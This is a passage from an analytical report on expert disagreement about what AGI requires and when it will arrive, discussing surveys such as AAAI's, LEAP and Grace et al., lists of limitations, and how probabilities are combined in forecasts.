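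| Causal models | Is it necessary, possible and feasible to build explanatory models of the environment with deep learning? | Largely settled whether robust agents need them, but not whether networks can learn them for complicated real situations |
| Planning | Will complex enough training environments produce long-term planning? | Moved towards the optimists, as the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling |
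| Intervention | Will deep learning support, and require, learning by acting in a complex real environment? | Moved least, as agents learn by acting in software but much less in the physical world |

On generalisation, the two sides often focused on different parts of the same result. Suppose a network trained to recognise animals in daytime photographs correctly labels 95 per cent of new daytime photographs but only 60 per cent of night-time ones.

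The optimists were impressed by results like the first figure. The network had found useful features without anyone telling it about fur or ears, and they thought that more data and computation might bring entirely new skills such as reasoning. The pessimists counted generalisation among the missing skills. They argued that deep learning needs disproportionately more data for each new feature of the world it has to handle. In the example, developers would have to collect photographs taken at night, then in fog, then in snow. One pessimist said that deep learning works well with plenty of labelled examples and a fairly well-defined task, which doesn't describe many of the tasks people care about.

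GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against the stronger form of this argument, because the model learned non-public games by playing them. Its poor judgment in Epoch AI's tests supports the weaker claim that performance drops when a task has no clear measure of success.

The optimists tended to answer any proposed limitation by saying either that deep learning would overcome it or that intelligence didn't need it. It is difficult to argue that intelligence doesn't need causal models, because Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that adapts well to a wide enough range of changes must have learned one. The claim that deep learning will acquire causal models is easier to defend, and Astra's notes on its games are evidence that it sometimes does.

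The pessimists usually thought that overcoming a limitation of this kind required an insight that scaling would not supply. Their best remaining argument is that more data may not show which of two causal explanations is right, as with the hospital's records. A language model partly avoids this problem because it can learn from the written results of millions of experiments. But where nobody has done the experiment, the model would have to run it or have someone else run it. The dispute about causal models therefore depends partly on the dispute about intervention, where there has been the least progress.

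### The survey behind the 76 per cent

The figure that sceptics of scaling quote most often comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 76 per cent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey accompanied AAAI (2025), a report by 24 experienced researchers on the future of the field, published in March of that year. Of the 475 respondents, 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

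The 76 per cent may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on AI that acts in the physical world. The percentages AAAI gives for AI agents are consistent with about 167 people answering. If a similar number answered the question about scaling, chance could shift the result by about six percentage points either way, which would still leave a large majority.

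Self-selection is a more serious problem. Researchers who work on alternatives to large networks had a particular reason to take part, since the question was whether their work is needed. Academics also seldom get to train the leading models, which AAAI notes are too large and expensive for universities to develop. A survey of company researchers would have a different bias, because many of them would lose money if scaling failed. The 76 per cent figure shows that doubts about scaling were common among academics in the field around the start of 2025, but not what the whole field thought then, and still less what researchers think after the results of 2026.

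The question asked about "current AI approaches", which would include language models but also, for example, reinforcement learning in simulated worlds and systems that combine networks with symbolic reasoning. Several press reports narrowed it to language models. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* did so in its headline, although the article itself refers to "scaling existing AI systems". RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* said that a significant majority doubted large language model technology would lead to AGI. TechSpot's phrase, "current AI models", was closer to the survey's wording.

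The narrower wording changes the finding. Someone who thought language models were a dead end but expected AGI from scaling up reinforcement learning could have answered "likely", which under the headline would look like confidence in language models. Someone who expected AGI from a language model with one new invention, such as a lasting memory, could have answered "unlikely" because scaling alone would not be enough. Their answer would then be mistaken for doubt about language models.

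The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as companies began to release models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Respondents could have seen these models as a scaled-up version of the current approach or as the start of a new one, which also makes their answers ambiguous.

### What the respondents thought about explanation

Of the respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 72.5 per cent chose "Explanations can be provided" as a property a process must have to count as reasoning, and 37.4 per cent chose guaranteed correctness.

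This is the strongest support in any of these surveys for the claim that AGI must be explainable by definition. If an AGI must be able to reason, and reasoning must come with explanations, then an AGI must be able to provide them. But the option doesn't require the explanation to be faithful, so the result supports requiring checkable reasons more than it supports requiring accurate reports of a system's inner workings.

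AAAI also reports that 71.7 per cent of the same group rated explainability and verifiability as very important. Among those who answered on trustworthiness, 70 per cent thought it important for models to be able to describe their reasoning, and 61 per cent wanted understandable models to be used more in place of neural networks. These figures suggest broad support for explainability as a condition for relying on AI, but they don't show whether respondents thought developers could build AGI without it.

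TechSpot quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who contributed to the report, criticizing the vast investments in scaling. He thought they had come without a comparable effort to understand the resulting systems.

When respondents were asked how much of the technique behind human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, 61.8 per cent said at least half. That estimate now looks too high, unless using Lean to check a proof counts as part of the reasoning. The question may have had no clear answer, since it is hard to say what percentage of a proof checked that way is symbolic.

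### Interviews with people who expect scaling to work

*Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, summarises interviews with experts inside and outside the institute, along with a literature review and a workshop. The institute asked what obstacles remained between current models and AI that could automate most cognitive labour, which it calls AGI for short.

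According to the interview study, most of its participants believe continued scaling of language models will be enough, and they were chosen because the study's aim was to examine what might delay AGI in the relatively near future. Its findings therefore don't represent the full range of expert opinion, but comparing them with the AAAI survey can show which weaknesses both camps recognise.

Even these experts saw many limitations in the models. The full report identifies eight, and the summary describes six. Models do worse at tasks whose results are hard to check, and at tasks that take people more than a few hours. They struggle in messy surroundings. For example, Claude failed to make a profit when Anthropic put it in charge of a vending machine. Models also make confident mistakes, adapt poorly to particular jobs, and rarely produce original ideas of scientific value.

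Several of these weaknesses make one another worse. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, will complete a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. Better reliability alone would therefore let models do longer tasks.

Some interviewees thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning. AISI describes two ways models might become more adaptable. Developers could let them use much more context at once, or find efficient ways to adjust their weights for a particular use. The first could come from scaling, while the second would probably need new methods.

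Progress on the six has been uneven. The institute cited a trend in which the length of software tasks that models could complete doubled about every seven months, a rate that would allow month-long tasks by 2030. METR now puts the doubling time at about four months. Most interviewees considered the lack of original insight a major shortcoming. The proofs of November 2026 have removed that objection for mathematics, but the rejection of the AI-written papers in the trials by Kapoor and his colleagues suggests that it remains for research where nobody can check the answer by computer.

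### How the lists have changed

Lists of what AI lacks predate all of these studies. Gary Marcus published one of the best known in January 2018, giving ten limitations of deep learning. On transfer, the blog post *Deep learning* (2018) summarises his argument as saying that a network breaks down when a task changes even slightly, because it never learned the underlying concepts. He also complained that networks were not transparent enough.

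Demis Hassabis has answered the same question for years, so his answers can be compared over time. In 2017 and 2018 he stressed transfer and abstract concepts. In interviews in 2025 he complained that models were inconsistent, brilliant at some problems and poor at easier ones, and that they lacked planning, memory, continual learning and real creativity. In early 2026 he told Kantrowitz that the missing pieces included continual learning, better memory and long-term planning.

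| List | Transfer | Explainability | Continual learning or memory | Planning or long tasks | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2018 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cremer's interviews, 2019–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Świechowski, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Gaps in current systems, AAAI, 2025 | No | Discussed under trust and reasoning | Yes | Yes | Discussed under trust |
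| Six limitations, AISI | Under other names | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hassabis, 2025–26 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The AAAI entries for memory and planning rely on The Decoder, which reports that the panel also found gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world.

Explainability has largely dropped out of the lists of missing capabilities. All three lists compiled before 2023 included it, but more recent ones either omit it or treat it as a matter of trust. The most likely reason is that models improved greatly while staying opaque, so opacity no longer looked like an obstacle to further progress. Researchers still care about it. The AI Security Institute left explainability out of the six limitations it described, but has warned elsewhere that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

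Transfer is no longer a heading of its own, but part of the problem is still discussed under other names. AISI reports that models are expert at checkable tasks but lag at others, which means their skills don't carry over well from one kind of work to another. This complaint is narrower than in 2018, when Marcus could say that networks failed after minor changes to a task. Inconsistency is sometimes a transfer problem too, as when a model solves an olympiad question but fails an easier one that needs the same idea.

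Cremer's interviewees had already named both memory and continual learning, and flexible memory was one of the two canaries in 2020. These concerns became more prominent as other items dropped off the lists.

Some of the apparent change may come from who wrote each list. Marcus and Świechowski set out to explain why deep learning was not enough, whereas the institute mostly asked people who thought it was. Hassabis runs a company that sells these systems, and might emphasise problems he expects it to solve. But his list changed while he stayed in the same job. The AAAI panel and the institute's interviewees also agreed in naming continual learning, even though the survey respondents were mostly sceptical of scaling and the interviewees mostly expected it to work.

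### Facts, definitions and new approaches

Some of the disagreement is over factual questions that experiments can settle, such as whether practice on checkable tasks will improve a model's judgment on other tasks, and whether networks can keep learning while in use without losing old skills. Cremer proposed that pessimists set tasks that would make them more optimistic if a machine succeeded, and that optimists try to solve those tasks with deep learning.

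Chollet's ARC-AGI tests come close to her proposal. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 showed that it could learn small games, but this would have done more to resolve the wider argument if both sides had agreed beforehand what such a score would imply about other kinds of work.

Other disagreements come from definitions. Cremer asked about matching an average adult on cognitive tests, while the institute asked about automating most cognitive labour. AAAI's survey used the term AGI, which, as The Decoder notes, has no formal definition in the field. Someone might expect scaled-up models to do most office work by 2030 but still be unable to learn a new profession as a person does. That person could, without contradiction, tell the institute that scaling would be enough and tell AAAI that it wouldn't. Cremer suspected a similar problem in her own interviews, because people seemed to mean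 different things by "abstraction" and "generalisation". In the animal example, two experts could agree on both percentages and still disagree about whether the network generalises.

The disagreement over what counts as a new approach is the hardest of these to resolve, because both sides can cite the same history as evidence that they were right, as they do with the recent fall in pretraining loss. People who said in 2020 that deep learning could reach human-level mathematics can point to the proofs, while those who said that scaling up GPT-3 would not get there can point to what developers had to add, such as reinforcement learning and changes in the architecture. Cremer's interviewees already disagreed about what deep learning was, and she warned that its definition would change.

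Continual learning will probably revive the same argument. Supporters of scaling will credit longer contexts if a future model learns a job by keeping excellent notes and rereading them. If it learns by safely changing its own weights, Tworek and others who want a new architecture will say they were right, even though the model might still be a large neural network trained on text.

A survey could avoid much of this by describing a specific system and test instead of asking about "current approaches". For example, it could ask whether a model trained like Astra, but with 100 times the computation and no new way to store what it learns, could do an accountant's job unaided after a month of corrections. Two researchers who answered no would agree about what scaling can do in that case, even if one called the missing piece a small improvement and the other a new paradigm.

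## When experts expect AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the system it has in mind in more detail than most pollsters do before asking when that system will arrive. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the paper that introduced the project, describes a panel of 339 experts. The institute also puts its questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people whose past forecasts have scored well for accuracy.

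### An 80 per cent chance this century

In its eighth wave of questions, in April and May 2026, the panel considered a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.

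The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert's middle estimate was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a middle estimate of 2047.

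The years apply only to futures in which AGI arrives this century. To get the overall chance by a given year, one has to multiply by the 80 per cent:

$$\text{by 2039: } 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.20$$

$$\text{by 2050: } 0.8 \times 0.50 = 0.40$$

$$\text{by 2065: } 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.60$$

The answers imply that the chance of AGI by 2050 is below 50 per cent, so "Experts expect AGI by 2050" is a misleading summary. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065.

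These products are approximate, because the expert who gave the middle answer to one question may not have given the middle answer to the other.

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance it comes by 2050, if it comes | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **30%** |

Multiplying the medians gives 40 per cent, but the median of the experts' own overall chances is 30 per cent. An exact figure for LEAP would require multiplying each panelist's answers together before taking the median.

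The question was also about agreement among panelists, so it doesn't measure exactly when they expect AGI to exist. A panelist who believes AGI has already arrived might still give a late date, because colleagues could take years to accept it. But the wording lets the institute settle the forecast later by polling the panel.

The institute also asked the panel what would enable or block AGI by 2040, which is the panel question most relevant to whether AGI has prerequisites. Its summary of that wave gives the expected dates but not the answers to this question. The ninth and tenth waves covered AI's risks and benefits.

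### All tasks by 2047, all occupations by 2116

The largest survey of AI researchers took place in October 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they called "high-level machine intelligence". They asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, which they called "full automation of labor".

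The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, and a 50 per cent chance that every occupation could be automated by 2116. This 69-year gap is hard to justify. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so once machines could do every task, there should be few occupations left to automate, if any.

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they point to differences between the questions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had just given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult jobs one by one may have made the automation of all jobs seem further away.

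A smaller change in wording also made a large difference. Half the respondents saw a list of years and gave the probability for each. The other half saw a list of probabilities and gave the year for each. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group expected a 50 per cent chance in 34 years, around 2057, and the second in 17 years, around 2040.

On explainability, they asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the AI would correctly explain its decisions in a way people could understand. Most respondents thought this unlikely, and only about a fifth gave it better than even odds.

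That is a forecast about faithful self-explanation, and so far the doubters look right, because models are getting better at reasoning without visible steps. But the forecast doesn't show whether researchers considered faithful self-explanation necessary for AGI. Someone who did could consistently expect opaque systems in 2028 and AGI in 2047 by assuming that explanation would improve in between. A better question would have been how likely high-level machine intelligence is to arrive while users still can't know the true reasons for its choices. Anyone who answered "zero" would believe that explainability must come first.

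### A Chinese survey with no end date

Only 29 per cent of respondents to Zeng and Sun's 2021 survey in China were AI scholars or developers. More than 76 per cent of the respondents in AI thought strong AI was achievable. The most common prediction for when it would arrive was 2050, followed by "after 2120".

Zeng and Sun report that 89 per cent of participants chose "after 2120" or an earlier date. They compare this with foreign surveys in which researchers gave strong AI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by dates ranging from 2109 to 2118, and suggest that Chinese scholars may expect it somewhat later. The comparison doesn't work, because "after 2120" has no upper limit. The 89 per cent shows mainly that few participants thought strong AI would never arrive. Grace and colleagues found the opposite in 2016, 2022 and 2023, when researchers with a first degree from Asia expected high-level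 machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

People's reasons for doubting strong AI included the limits of current technology, the complexity of the brain, and the idea that machines can't have consciousness or emotions. Zeng and Sun don't list transfer learning or explainability among the main reasons. Some distinguished participants said that people know very little about the essence of human intelligence, which resembles David Deutsch's argument that developers must understand intelligence before they can build it. Others cited a lack of "trustworthy guarantees" as a danger of strong AI, not as an obstacle to building it.

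### Forecasts of a few years

People who work on the dangers of advanced AI tend to expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, 59 leaders and thinkers in that field estimated when AI could do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Their median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2033. Half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. The definition includes manual work, and some respondents said their dates would have been earlier for computer-based jobs alone.

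The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects AGI even sooner. Its members are best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. They track several milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" is good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it is the milestone closest to AGI.

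A simplified version of their method shows how such a forecast works. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published the numbers that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its members, used for the automated coder. He estimated that AI was making software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The part of the speed-up above normal pace would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, and he thought it was doubling every five months:

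$$\log_2 19 \times 5 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

That points to about May 2028. But Anthropic's surveys of its own staff suggested a doubling time closer to three and a half months, even after the forecasters corrected for one unusually strong model. With that figure, the same calculation gives 15 months, or November 2027. Nobody has measured the doubling time well, so the forecast depends heavily on how much one trusts programmers' estimates of their own speed.

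The group moved its forecasts sharply earlier on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that they all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50 per cent.

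Their biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic, which they take to imply a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November.

If this did happen, a model that gave it so little chance needs revising. But outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate, and Tadepalli disputes it. Lifland and colleagues also extended several other trends, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Some of these also rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent sources would be. The group published quickly because it thought the matter urgent, and it acknowledges that the modelling may contain errors.

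All its dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. This matters for the safety claim about explainability, because if governments or companies refused to go further until they could understand their systems, AGI would come later than forecast, even without a technical obstacle.

### Why the dates differ

The table lists the forecasts by date. The LEAP figures are the approximate overall chances calculated above.

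| Who answered | When | What would have to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,032 people in China, 29% of them in AI | May–July 2021 | Strong AI, covering AGI and superintelligence | 2050 the most common choice, then "after 2120" |
| 1,714 authors of AI papers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| 774 authors of AI papers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people in every occupation | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
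| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | AI able to do over 90% of 2025 jobs, including physical ones | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2033 |
| LEAP's experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |
| The AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

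Differing definitions explain some of the spread in forecasts. LEAP's includes the word "every", so a single occupation that AI couldn't master could delay AGI, as LEAP defines it, by years. If AI outperformed nearly all accountants, lawyers and programmers but not psychotherapists, it would fail LEAP's test but might pass the safety leaders' test. The safety leaders' definition, however, also covers plumbing and hairdressing, which LEAP's leaves out.

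Who was sampled probably matters more. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away is unlikely to make a career of AGI safety, so a gathering of safety leaders will mostly contain people who expect it soon. They may still be right, and may have chosen that career because they understood the evidence early. But their agreement adds little to the arguments that persuaded them.

The forecasters also disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development. If it does, the last stage before AGI could take months, and the AI Futures Project's dates become plausible. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the argument that automated research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

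### What prerequisites would do to a forecast

None of these forecasters published separate odds for solving transfer and explainability. An example with invented numbers shows how much those odds would matter.

Suppose the chance that researchers solve transfer by 2040 is 60 per cent, the chance that they solve explainability by then is 30 per cent, and the two are independent. If AGI requires both, its chance of arriving by 2040 can't be higher than

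$$0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$$

If AGI requires only transfer learning, the limit is 60 per cent. These are upper limits because AGI might also need other things, such as continual learning.

Now suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI requires transfer but gives only a 25 per cent chance that it also requires explainability. The limit becomes a weighted average:

$$0.25 \times 0.18 + 0.75 \times 0.60 = 0.495$$

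The limit depends heavily on whether the forecaster thinks AGI requires explainability. It is 60 per cent for someone certain that it doesn't and 18 per cent for someone certain that it does, falling by 0.42 points with each extra percentage point of confidence. Someone certain that it does could accept the figure of roughly 20 per cent by 2039 that LEAP's answers imply only if they were more hopeful about solving one of the two problems.

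The assumption that the two problems are independent is doubtful. Zhang Bo and his colleagues think that networks fail to transfer what they learn partly because they are opaque, so progress on one problem would help with the other. In the extreme case, researchers who solve explainability always solve transfer too. The chance of solving both is then 30 per cent, and the forecaster's limit rises to 52.5 per cent. But progress on one problem could also hinder the other, since some changes that make models more capable also make their reasoning harder to follow. If there were no chance of solving both by 2040, the limit would fall to 45 per cent. The relation between the two problems therefore shifts the limit by a few points, while whether AGI requires explainability at all can shift it by 42.

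The calculation applies to the definitional and engineering claims. Someone who holds only the safety claim should include explainability only in a forecast of when developers could build AGI responsibly, not in a forecast of when they could build it at all.

### Multiplying many stages

Multiplying probabilities becomes less reliable as the list of prerequisites grows. If someone names ten things that AGI requires by 2040 and gives each an 80 per cent chance, the product is 11 per cent, so AGI looks unlikely even though each step looks likely. At 90 per cent each, the product is 35 per cent, and at 95 per cent it is 60 per cent. Few people can tell whether their confidence in a research breakthrough is 80 or 95 per cent, but the difference changes the result by a factor of more than five.

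The method also assumes that each step is necessary. Researchers are working on at least seven routes to AGI, and a problem that blocks one may not affect another. A forecaster who had relied on Cremer and Whittlestone's map and counted flexible memory as a necessary step toward analogy would have multiplied by a number that did not belong in the calculation.

Success at one stage is also evidence that later stages will succeed. If a new method solves continual learning, its inventors may well have found something that also improves planning and reliability. Each stage's probability should therefore be estimated as if all the earlier stages had succeeded, and this is often much higher than its probability considered alone. People find it hard to imagine that seven difficult stages have already succeeded when they judge the eighth, so they tend to judge it by how hard it looks today.

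A list of possible routes to AGI can make success look more likely than it is. Ten independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance, would give a 65 per cent chance that at least one works. But the routes share many obstacles, such as the difficulty of training AI to make judgments that nobody can check automatically, so they would tend to fail together, and the chance that at least one works would be lower.

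The 69-year gap in the 2023 survey may be an example of this problem. Respondents who had first considered surgeons and shop assistants, then searched for the hardest job to automate, had in effect listed stages. One safeguard is to estimate the overall chance both directly and by stages, then investigate any large difference.

### Framing and arithmetic

Even experienced forecasters can give very different answers when a question is worded differently. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from November 2025, cites an earlier study by the institute on human extinction. When respondents gave the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5 per cent. When they gave it as "1 in" some number, after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000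 times lower.

In the post, the critic mainly objected to a LEAP question that offered three scenarios for 2030, "slow", "moderate" and "rapid". Even the "slow" scenario included AI that could do about half of freelance programming jobs of up to eight hours, and robots that could make coffee in some homes. The critic argued that this would lead people to treat large advances as a minimum. One of the researchers replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, which left room for progress slower than the "slow" scenario, and that some people thought that scenario had already happened.

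The critic also noticed that panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario, but the institute had reported those shares as probabilities. The two differ, since someone who is 90 per cent sure that a candidate will win an election may expect that candidate to get only 55 per cent of the vote. The institute corrected its report. The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids this mistake, because the institute asked for the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

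Some of the difference between surveys can also come from how researchers analyse the answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that researchers have to turn each person's few answers into a complete curve and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgment. Grace and colleagues averaged the curves, whereas LEAP reports medians. If three people give AGI a 90, 20 and 10 per cent chance by 2040, the average is 40 per cent and the median is 20.

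### Forecasts that events overtook

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024, more than a year after the survey of 2,778 authors, and describes the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came in September 2026, about 28 years before that date.

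LEAP's experts did better but were still surprised. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that they were divided, with a quarter giving about 81 per cent and another quarter only 30. One early success can't show that a 60 per cent forecast was wrong, but Todd found a run of errors in the same direction, which is stronger evidence.

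Todd compared forecasts with results from the previous 18 months. He had been more bullish than most of the panel about the FrontierMath problems, expecting AI to score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. It had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and Todd thinks they were off by no more than about a year.

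Some forecasts of AI progress soon looked too low. In LEAP's eighth wave, panelists predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. The public's median was 3 hours, the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the task length AI could complete half the time would reach about 24 hours by December. Within two months it had risen from about 5 hours to about 12, though the uncertainty around the second figure was very wide.

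Past accuracy doesn't seem to show whether superforecasters or subject experts deserve more trust on AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts the two groups made in 2022 on 38 questions about AI and other risks, and finds that they were about equally accurate overall.

Forecasters have made large mistakes in both directions, although recently they have mostly underestimated the pace of progress, so it would be too simple to move every AGI date earlier. By 2023, researchers had given later dates for 15 of 18 tasks they had forecast in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that people who answered both the 2016 survey and a second one in 2019 pushed their date for even odds of high-level machine intelligence back from 2062 to 2076. In 2024, by contrast, Jerry Tworek thought AGI might come the next year.

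Most of Todd's examples also have clear scores, whereas almost all of these definitions of AGI include the abilities that AI is slowest to develop. A forecaster could have badly underestimated progress in mathematics and still be right that AI won't match strong professionals in every office job until the 2050s. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

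LEAP's panelists gave their AGI dates before GPT-6 Astra's release, the Navier–Stokes solution, and METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. If the institute asks the same panelists again, it can see how much those events changed their minds. It could also ask how likely AGI is to arrive while its decisions remain opaque, which would show for the first time how many of them think explainability has to come first.
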